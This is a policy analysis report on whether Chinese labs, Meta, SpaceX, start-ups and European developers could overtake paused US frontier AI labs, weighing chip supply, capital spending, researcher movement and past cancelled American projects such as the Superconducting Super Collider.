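Chinese labs that lose access to chips abroad will look for them at home, where there are already too few. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed foreign sales because it can't satisfy Chinese customers. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, those chips would amount to about 60% of one Colossus 2.

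*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei is producing roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses to print the smallest circuits. SMIC's chips therefore perform worse, and it wastes more of each wafer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC will still be behind in 2027 and 2028.

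The tightest limit for now is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives a gap of about 100 times, so Chinese memory alone would let Huawei make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would still reach only 11%. (The current gap of 25 times is smaller than the memory figures alone imply, presumably because Huawei is still using foreign memory it stockpiled earlier.)

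Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030. Until then, Huawei will rely on connecting more chips, using Atlas systems that join up to 15,488 through optical links. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's newer chips. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than 40% of Colossus 2's compute. Newer chips may be more efficient, but a cluster that size would take a sizeable share of Huawei's output.

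Chinese chips can already train large models. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on these chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. China therefore has a training industry that Washington can't shut down, though it is much smaller than the American one.

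US export policy could change China's supply of AI chips faster than Huawei can. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so those chips would also provide more computing power than China's whole stock at the end of 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the US government has considered exports of such chips to China case by case since January 2026, whereas before it would normally have refused them.

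Smuggling could also continue. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could explain the difference of roughly $3 billion.

### Whether better methods make up for fewer chips

Chinese models are less far behind than China's computing power alone would suggest. Huxiu estimates that China has as much computing power available for training as the US had in mid-2023. Based on scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, it estimates that Chinese models should lag by more than two years. The article puts the actual lag at six to eight months and concludes that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as those laws predict.

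At least some of this efficiency is probably real. DeepSeek invented a technique that cuts by 93% a large part of the memory a model needs while answering, and much of the Chinese industry adopted it within a year. Several labs accept a change to their training methods only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model in two months on only 2,048 Nvidia chips. In theory, Horinger could repeat that run in a little over a day. Z.ai says the new design of its GLM-5.4 lets a model with 750 billion parameters perform like one with 2 to 3 trillion.

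But the four-to-seven figure is a remainder that counts as efficiency whatever the chip count can't explain. Undeclared chips, rented foreign clusters, distilling American models and copying ideas that American labs had already tested at great expense would all raise it. If the leading US labs stopped, some of these sources would disappear, so the figure is an upper limit on what Chinese methods could achieve alone.

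The remainder also measures Chinese labs against a general prediction, which American labs may beat too. Efficient methods help any lab that has chips, and Chinese developers publish many of theirs. Meta and SpaceX could use those methods on clusters many times the size of Horinger. If a slowdown covered only the three leading labs, Chinese research on efficiency might help an American follower more than a Chinese one.

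## How much money followers can spend

Meta will spend more on data centers and equipment in 2026 than Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu combined. The largest Chinese companies could still afford a frontier training run, because a shortage of chips has held them back more than a shortage of cash. Chinese start-ups and European developers would need outside funding.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

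*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to Congress in April 2026, compared companies' planned capital expenditure, which is spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion in three years. Both figures are now too low. By the end of October, the American companies' own forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alibaba spent almost a third of its three-year sum between April and September.

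| Spender | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 131 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 |
| **Four US companies** | **about 410** | **720–740** |
| Alibaba | about 17 | about 35, at its April–September pace |
| Tencent | 11 | about 37, if the fourth quarter matches the third |
| ByteDance | about 21 | 23, planned in December 2025 |
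| Baidu | about 2 | no forecast |
| **Four Chinese companies** | **about 50** | **95–100** |
| Mistral | under 1 | about 2, announced for sites in France and Sweden |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | 4–5 | 16–20, forecast in February |
| EU gigafactory programme | none | 23 in total, over several years |

The four American companies are therefore outspending the four Chinese ones by between seven and eight to one. ByteDance's figure is the least reliable in the table, because the company is private and the plan comes from year-old press reports. Its two main rivals have since raised their spending steeply, so it has probably done the same. Microsoft's 2025 figure is much higher than the $80 billion in Chan's testimony, because Chan took that number from a plan Microsoft published in January 2025.

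JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives a narrower gap for 2025, five to one, with US firms spending $490 billion and Chinese firms $98 billion. The gap is presumably narrower because the bank counted many more companies. Dozens of separate companies control the Chinese total, so it is a weaker guide to what any one developer can spend.

Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of spending on AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Tencent's, by contrast, leaves out some of the computing power the company pays for. *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Tencent had a free cash outflow of 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have had an inflow of 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Those payments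 must have come to 86 billion yuan, or about $13 billion, on top of $12 billion of capital expenditure.

Europe's biggest spender in the table, Nebius, builds data centers largely for Microsoft and Meta, so most of its spending adds to American capacity. The €20 billion for the EU's gigafactories is less than half of what Google spends in a quarter, and the EU wants private investors to supply much of it.

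### Cash, debt and valuations

A company can spend more than it earns for a while, so its spending this year doesn't show how much it could spend in an emergency. Estimates usually start with operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after paying its running costs. Subtracting capital expenditure leaves free cash flow. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

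The American companies have nearly reached that point. Their combined free cash flow over the 12 months to September was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google, Meta and Microsoft also made almost $900 billion of new AI-related commitments in the second quarter alone, according to 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese financial news agency. These commitments cover many years and include rent and electricity as well as equipment. JPMorganChase considers the borrowing manageable so far, and puts technology companies' share of bond issuance at about 4% in 2026 and 10% by 2030.

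Alibaba's finances are more strained. Its operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), and 15.7 billion in the third, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026). That covered only a third of its capital expenditure. But it had $70 billion in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, enough to cover outflows on this scale for about three years, not counting its debts. In August it raised another HK$80 billion ($10 billion) by selling new shares, all of it meant for AI.

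Tencent went from 58 billion yuan of net cash in June to 14 billion yuan of net debt in September. That debt is small compared with its operating profit, which by its own adjusted measure is 68 billion yuan a quarter. At the end of 2025 it also held almost $100 billion of shares in other listed companies. It could sell some of these shares, though probably not quickly or at full price.

Start-ups have no such reserves, so their spending depends more on their valuations. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, selling about 7% of the company. Mistral raised €1.7 billion that month at a valuation of €11.7 billion. To raise as much as Anthropic at that valuation, it would have had to sell more than half of itself. The Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax raised roughly $1.2 billion between them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while Anthropic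 raised more than 50 times as much in its funding round that May.

JPMorganChase cites an OECD estimate that the United States attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, and China 5%. A Chinese start-up that wanted to take over the frontier would almost certainly need funding from Alibaba, Tencent or the state.

### What the Chinese state adds

China's new national venture capital fund is nominally worth $138 billion over 20 years. Chan notes that robotics is one of its main targets, and the fund is also supposed to support other technologies, such as quantum computing. Spread evenly, it would provide about $7 billion a year, which Amazon spends in eight days. A separate AI fund for early-stage projects has about $8 billion.

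The Chinese state has put more into making chips. The third round of its semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion, and Chan describes government support for almost every part of the supply chain. This support could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but it does little for a lab that wants to train a model next year, because new factories still need equipment that China can't import or make well.

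Electricity is China's clearest cost advantage, but American companies can find similar prices in some regions. Electricity averaged $0.08 per kilowatt-hour in China in late 2025, compared with $0.18 in the United States, according to JPMorganChase. Around Dallas, a major data center region, it costs $0.06–0.08, slightly less than the $0.07–0.09 around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

Most of the money goes on equipment, so cheaper land and construction save relatively little. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networks, and 35% on data centers. If a Chinese company built the same data centers for half the price, its total bill would fall by less than a fifth. It would also need bigger power and cooling systems, because Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient.

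China's greater advantage may be speed. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and JPMorganChase cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much as the United States by 2030. If China ever gets enough chips, it should be able to install them quickly. American companies have plenty of chips but too few powered data centers to run them in. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

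### What a billion dollars buys

A dollar buys less computing in China for several reasons. SMIC's older machines produce more defective chips, which raises the cost of the good ones. Demand exceeds supply, so sellers can charge high prices. Smuggled Nvidia chips also include the smuggler's markup.

Suppose two companies each have $1 billion for hardware. One buys Nvidia racks, which each hold 72 Blackwell chips and cost roughly $3 million in 2025. The other buys Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, which each hold 384 Ascend 910C chips and reportedly cost about $8.2 million. Prices have since risen, so these figures are only illustrative.

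| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Systems bought | 333 | 122 |
| Chips | 24,000 | 46,800 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 60,000 | 35,600 |
| Power draw, without cooling | 43 megawatts | 68 megawatts |
| Electricity per year, at the national average price | $68 million | $48 million |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent per year | about $1,100 | about $1,300 |

The Nvidia buyer gets about 70% more computing. The Huawei buyer's cheaper electricity doesn't make up for this, because that buyer pays less than half as much per kilowatt-hour but needs more than two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. In Texas, the Nvidia buyer's electricity bill would be less than half the one in the table.

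Press reports in 2025 put the markup on smuggled Blackwell servers at around 50%. Even at that price, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than it would buy from Huawei, which helps explain why smuggling persists. If the four Chinese companies could buy only Huawei systems, the American advantage of seven or eight to one in money would become about 13 to one in computing power.

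The example assumes that both buyers can get as many chips as they want, which has often been untrue in China. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that Tencent's capital expenditure fell by 24% in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, even though its profit rose by 19%. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the company's low spending that year to the availability of AI chips rather than a change of strategy.

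A year later, Tencent's quarterly spending was six times as high. Some of the increase went toward higher prices rather than more computing. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment to stay expensive through 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau also warned that chip restrictions could delay Tencent's next model, even though the company plans to keep spending at about its current rate.

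Alibaba's position is similar. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November that the company might lower its long-term investment plans because governments were changing their rules on computing power (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The company hopes its own chips will fill part of the gap, and a new one, the Zhenwu V900, is due in early 2027.

### The price of a frontier run

Completing a frontier training run in six months would take about 640,000 H100s, or 256,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At the November rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, that would cost

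256,000 chips × 4,380 hours × $7.19 ≈ $8 billion

Tencent spent more than that on capital expenditure in a single quarter. Alibaba could also pay for such a run, and ByteDance probably could. The full cost of catching up would be several times higher, because labs use a lot of computing on experiments and failed attempts before the final run. A large Chinese company that made it a priority could still afford this, if anyone would rent it the chips.

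Carrying the frontier forward would soon cost much more. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a run at the end of 2027 would cost $35–40 billion at the same rental price. Better chips and methods would reduce the cost, but it could still exceed any Chinese company's 2026 capital budget. Money would become a serious limit for individual Chinese companies after they had caught up, unless the Chinese state helped pay. The state could easily afford to, since $40 billion is about 0.2% of the country's annual output.

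### Would investors back the followers?

The objection to slowing down depends on money moving to whoever kept going. That might happen, because the first company to pass the paused labs could charge the highest prices in the market, which no follower can do now.

But followers also cost less to fund because there is a leader. Investors in Zhipu or Moonshot pay mostly for methods that American labs have shown to work. Without a leader, they would also have to pay for methods that fail, with much less money to absorb the losses. Some would probably decline to invest. JPMorganChase notes that the cost of keeping up has already led some Chinese developers to stop giving away their best models.

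This matters less for the big companies, which build data centers mainly to serve customers. Alibaba's revenue from AI products has more than doubled year on year for 13 straight quarters, and Wu expects computing investments to pay for themselves within three years. That business would continue if the frontier stopped advancing. But Alibaba's research lab and AI apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, so the company has to keep funding them with profits from shopping and cloud services.

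Stock market reactions in July suggest that investors don't automatically support an American follower either. Amazon's shares rose by almost 10% and Microsoft's by more than 15% after both reported faster growth in their cloud businesses. Meta's fell by more than 7%, partly because of its high spending and partly because of its weak sales outlook. Meta was building AI mostly for its own products, while Amazon and Microsoft were renting computing power to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These were reactions to a single set of results. Still, if the leading labs cut back on computing, the cloud companies would lose some of the revenue that now justifies their spending.

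In the autumn, investors became more cautious about AI. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to new data centers. Companies with strong businesses can withstand such a fall for some time. Two weeks later, Tencent still planned to spend near its peak through 2027. The American forecasts date from before the worst day, but all four companies then expected to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined trillion dollars likely unless the industry deliberately slowed down.

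A longer slump would hurt followers more than leaders, because start-ups depend on new investors and companies with negative free cash flow depend on lenders. The autumn fall also shows that investors can withdraw from the whole industry at once. If the leading labs stopped because their models were dangerous, investors might well expect regulators to act against the followers next, and invest outside AI instead.

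American investors who wanted to back Chinese labs would face legal barriers in both countries. The US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and the Chinese government is preparing its own limits. After Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose founders had moved from China to Singapore, the Chinese government barred the founders from leaving the country and ordered the companies to undo the deal. Private money leaving the leading US labs would therefore go mainly to other American companies. Gulf investors could choose more freely, but so far they have mostly preferred American firms.

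### Where the unsold chips would go

If the labs bought fewer chips, the cloud companies would be affected first, because they have signed the purchase contracts. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September. It would have to find new customers, use the equipment itself or negotiate its way out of the contracts.

Meta and SpaceX could legally buy as much hardware as they could pay for. Meta's free cash flow is already negative, so it would have to borrow or wait for prices to fall. Lower prices would also help Chinese companies, which lack access to the best chips but buy many of the same ordinary components. Alibaba gave rising component prices as one reason its capital expenditure grew by 60% in a year.

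The most advanced chips would reach China in large numbers only through smuggling or a change in US policy. If American orders collapsed, Nvidia would have a strong reason to ask for more export licences, and Washington may grant them, as it did with the H200. If the four American companies spend about 65% of their 2026 budgets on servers and networks, as Google does, their combined spending on this equipment will be roughly $475 billion. Diverting a tenth of that to China would add an amount equal to half the four Chinese companies' total capital spending.

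## Where the researchers would go

Most researchers at a lab that slowed down would probably stay there or join another American company. Few established researchers in the United States have moved to China, and Chinese labs increasingly recruit people who have never worked abroad. Departing researchers' know-how would therefore help Meta, SpaceX or the remaining leading labs more than anyone overseas.

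### How many people build frontier models

The leading labs don't publish how many researchers they employ, but their total staff is easier to estimate. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was $6.6 million per employee, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Revenue for the second and third quarters was therefore more than $28 billion, which implies at least 4,300 employees. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people during 2026, according to a recruiter's guide, *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026).

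Many of these people don't do research. Epoch AI found that sales and related work made up the largest category of job openings at both companies. The credits on a model are a better guide to the number of researchers. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, including some marketing and design staff, and OpenAI's report on the safety of o1 had 265 authors. But the credits for one model leave out people who were already working on the next. A reasonable guess is 500 to 1,500 researchers at each leading lab, or 1,500 to 4,500 at all three.

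The core of a lab can be much smaller. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors between them, but only 31 people worked on all seven.

### The pool that labs recruit from

The best long-run data on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled authors whose papers the conference accepted in 2019 and recorded where each took a first degree (a rough proxy for country of origin), went to graduate school and worked. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. The Economist then applied the same method to 600 random papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors between them.

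| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Of those, still in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The American share has nearly halved, but the conference has grown so much that the United States still gained researchers, though much more slowly than China. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If the shares of authors also hold for papers, American institutions went from about 840 papers to 1,700, and Chinese institutions from about 160 to 1,960.

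NeurIPS figures are a poor measure of who can build a frontier model today. The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at labs that keep their results secret. The figures are more useful for estimating how many capable people a lab could hire, and by that estimate China has no shortage of them.

American labs also depend heavily on immigrants, and fewer are coming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. A long decline would hurt the leading labs, but it would take years to help a follower catch up.

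### What holds people in place

Much of a researcher's pay comes in shares. OpenAI's British subsidiary gave its 110 employees £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares last year, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report. Companies usually hand over such shares in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. A rival can make up the loss with a signing bonus, as Meta did in 2025.

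A slowed lab could also pay people to stay. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Paying 1,000 researchers $3 million a year each, about the London average, would cost $3 billion a year, or about 2% of that. Shares would give researchers less reason to stay if a slowdown lowered the share price, although Anthropic's rose on the day it announced its training delay.

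The law does little to stop moves within California, which has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since 1872, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Meta on Monday. British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, and employers can keep people on paid leave during their notice period. These rules protect Google DeepMind, which has a large London staff, more than OpenAI or Anthropic. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects new AI labs to hire more slowly, partly because of non-compete periods of six to twelve months. The best followers are only five to eight months behind the leading labs, so by the time a researcher has waited out a non-compete, much of what they know may already be in rivals' models.

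Researchers on work visas need their new employer to sponsor them, which is routine for a company like Meta but harder for a small start-up. Trade-secret law applies to everyone, though it is much easier for prosecutors to prove that someone copied files than that they remembered an idea. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips.

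### Staying for safety work

Researchers who move to safety work at the same company keep their shares and colleagues, and no law prevents the move. Anthropic is already moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, which is a large number for this field. In March, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone who works on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

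A lab that paused completely would have to find other work for many hundreds of people. Most of them know how to train models and run experiments, which alignment research also requires, but they would need good projects, experienced supervisors and chips. Some could work on products instead. Others joined to build the most capable models and would be unhappy doing anything else.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

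Nearly all the staff of a leading lab once threatened to leave. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to accept. Altman was back in charge five days after his dismissal.

Microsoft was an unusually good place to go because it had the chips, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's employees could have moved there together. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Since the board gave in, nobody knows how many would have left.

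The staff were not rebelling against a slowdown. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that concern about the pace of development had not caused it. But the episode shows that a lab's employees can overrule its board if a rich company is willing to hire them all. A lab that wanted to pause for long would need most of its researchers to agree, or at least to have no equally attractive offer from Meta or SpaceX.

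### What Meta's hiring campaign achieved

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring researchers. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) lists 12 who moved from OpenAI to Meta that year, including three who left OpenAI's Zurich office together. Software compiled the list from press reports, so it probably misses many less famous people. A second Keenable list, *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), includes only seven moves from OpenAI to Meta.

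Even 12 people would be only 2.5% of the number who contributed to GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August as planned. Those who left for Meta included Shengjia Zhao, who soon became chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. The group's first model, Muse Spark, brought Meta back to within about six months of the frontier. The researchers were only part of the reason, because Meta also had plenty of chips and a new source of training data.

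Meta also lost some of the people it hired. At least two researchers left for OpenAI in August 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI recruited a prominent researcher who had led Meta's superintelligence group (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to OpenAI. Within days, three more DeepMind researchers joined Anthropic, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper.

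These moves suggest that if one leading lab slowed alone, its departing researchers would mostly go to the other two. If all three slowed, Meta and SpaceX would be the obvious choices.

Start-ups have had trouble keeping senior people while the leading labs race ahead. FutureSearch reports that by mid-2026, Thinking Machines had lost about a third of its 42-person founding team and four of its six co-founders. Of those four, three returned to OpenAI and one went to Meta. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but few are senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A pause at the leading labs would make start-ups more attractive by comparison, though most would still lack the chips for a frontier training run.

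### Europe and the Gulf

Many of Europe's best-paid AI researchers already work for American companies. Matching the pay of OpenAI's 110 London employees for one year would cost roughly a sixth of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025. Mistral could pay mostly in shares, as OpenAI does, but candidates would have to believe the shares would rise a great deal. Local researchers are also in limited supply. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the British share of the world's AI researchers as small.

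The Gulf states can offer high salaries and low taxes, but there is little public evidence of researchers leaving the leading US labs for them. In either region, a few dozen experienced people could greatly improve a local lab, but they would not give it the computing power to pass the frontier.

### Returning to China

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who came from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. The 87 who remained did so through years of visa delays, prosecutions that often collapsed, and growing suspicion of Chinese scientists.

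More of the younger researchers may be returning to China. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, The Economist found that the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's results, because they followed people who already had positions in America, while The Economist's sample includes recent graduates deciding where to start their careers.

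About 15% of GPT-5's contributors, or roughly 72 people, had a degree from a Chinese institution. If they behaved like the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied, about seven would move to China over six years. If 28% eventually moved, about 20 would go. The 15% figure excludes people from China who earned all their degrees abroad, and a lab with more Chinese researchers could lose more. When Meta set up its superintelligence group, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list.

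But one person can make a big difference. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. More recently, two well-known researchers left American labs for China. Wu Yonghui went from Google to run AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December.

A pause in America would remove one reason for researchers to stay, the chance to work at the frontier. But those who went to China would have far fewer chips, and some who have returned complain of long hours and fierce competition. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries of just over $100,000, along with research grants and help with housing. Those salaries are a small fraction of what OpenAI pays, so a Chinese company would have to offer valuable shares as well.

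American law is another obstacle for some researchers. Since 2022, the US has restricted its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Those rules don't cover training AI models, but taking trade secrets to China can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act, as it did for Ding.

### Who built DeepSeek

China may not need many returnees. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up where the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers had studied and worked. Of the 201 whose history they could trace, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. An update they published with the Hoover Institution in June 2026 added two papers, and the proportion was almost the same, at 145 of 271 (53.5%).

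DeepSeek's core group has more foreign experience. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The Economist, by contrast, found that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 held a foreign degree. The studies define the core differently, and a researcher can spend a year at an American university without earning a degree there. In the 2025 study, 63% of the authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

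In the update, 70% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave America, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China. A study of OpenAI researchers would similarly find that most had stayed in America.

The more important finding for a pause is that a Chinese lab can stay within several months of the frontier with a mostly home-grown staff. The authors' careers can't show whether that staff could lead without American models to learn from.

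### Would people leave because a lab slowed?

Ambitious researchers want to be where the most advanced work is happening, as MIT Technology Review (2024) reported in covering MacroPolo's findings. The departures from Thinking Machines fit this pattern, and those from Google DeepMind, which had suffered setbacks with Gemini, may too. But these labs had fallen behind against their will while others moved ahead. If every leading lab slowed, no other lab would have more advanced models, at least at first, so researchers would have less reason to leave.

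Deliberate slowdowns provide little evidence so far about where researchers would go. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are short and recent, and Keenable's list of moves ends on 28 August.

Many researchers would welcome a slower pace, judging by the July statement. Its signatories include the scientific leaders of several companies that might otherwise hire people from slowed labs. *Pacing the Frontier* lists Zhao at Meta, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, and Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever. Most employees of the leading labs did not sign, though that doesn't mean they would quit over a pause.

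The researchers who did quit would probably be the ones least worried about the risks. Their move would make their old lab more cautious and their new one less so, and the frontier could pass to a company where fewer people would want another slowdown. Researchers have sorted themselves by their views on safety before. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety.

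### What a researcher can take along

Toner (2026) writes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a valuable secret about how to train a model may take up a few sentences, or only one, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer or country to another. Nobody can memorise the model itself, because its parameters fill several terabytes and its training data can run to trillions of words.

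Researchers also remember which experiments failed, which a lab that is behind can't learn from published models. That knowledge could save a new employer months of work and a lot of computing. Labs can limit what a departing researcher can pass on by telling each team only what it needs to know, but this slows their own research.

Most of this knowledge would help a follower catch up. To advance the frontier, the researchers who moved would have to find new methods, and they might be very good at that, since some of them found the current ones. But they would also need enough chips to test their ideas, so a move to Meta or SpaceX would do more for the frontier than a move to a Chinese lab or a start-up.

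### When AI agents do the research

Human researchers may soon matter less to AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up.

The company also published figures on how much its researchers spent on Codex, its coding agent. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI notes that this spending was doubling every month. He takes it as a sign that researchers find the agents valuable, but not as strong evidence that full automation of their work is close. Part of the growth might come from researchers switching from ChatGPT to Codex.

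As agents take over more of the routine work, a follower with plenty of chips will need fewer people to run its experiments. The few researchers who are best at choosing what to try could become more valuable, so losing ten of them might hurt a lab more than losing a hundred others. But anyone who left would have to give up access to their old lab's unreleased models and work with whatever agents their new employer had. A slowed lab would therefore keep a growing share of its research capacity even if many of its people left.

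## Cancelled American projects and what other countries did next

Chips, money and researchers limit what followers could do if the leading US labs stopped. American leaders have stopped before in other fields. Between 1971 and 1993 the United States gave up a supersonic airliner, the Moon landings, a breeder reactor and a giant particle collider while other countries had similar projects under way. All the foreign programmes continued, though the Soviet Moon programme lasted only another year and a half. Only the foreign breeder reactor programmes went further than the Americans had planned to.

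### The Super Collider

A particle collider sends two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions and smashes them together. Collisions with more energy can create heavier particles. In 1993 the most powerful collider was the Tevatron near Chicago, which reached 1.8 TeV (trillion electronvolts). The US government was building the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, with a ring 87 kilometres around and a planned energy of 40 TeV. Physicists hoped to use it to find the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the mechanism that gives other particles mass.

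The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $8–12 billion in 1990, according to Dylla's (2016) review of *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the project. In October 1993 the House of Representatives voted 282 to 143 to end it. Time's *The 2 Billion Hole* reported that taxpayers had little to show for their $2 billion except some buildings and almost 24 kilometres of tunnel.

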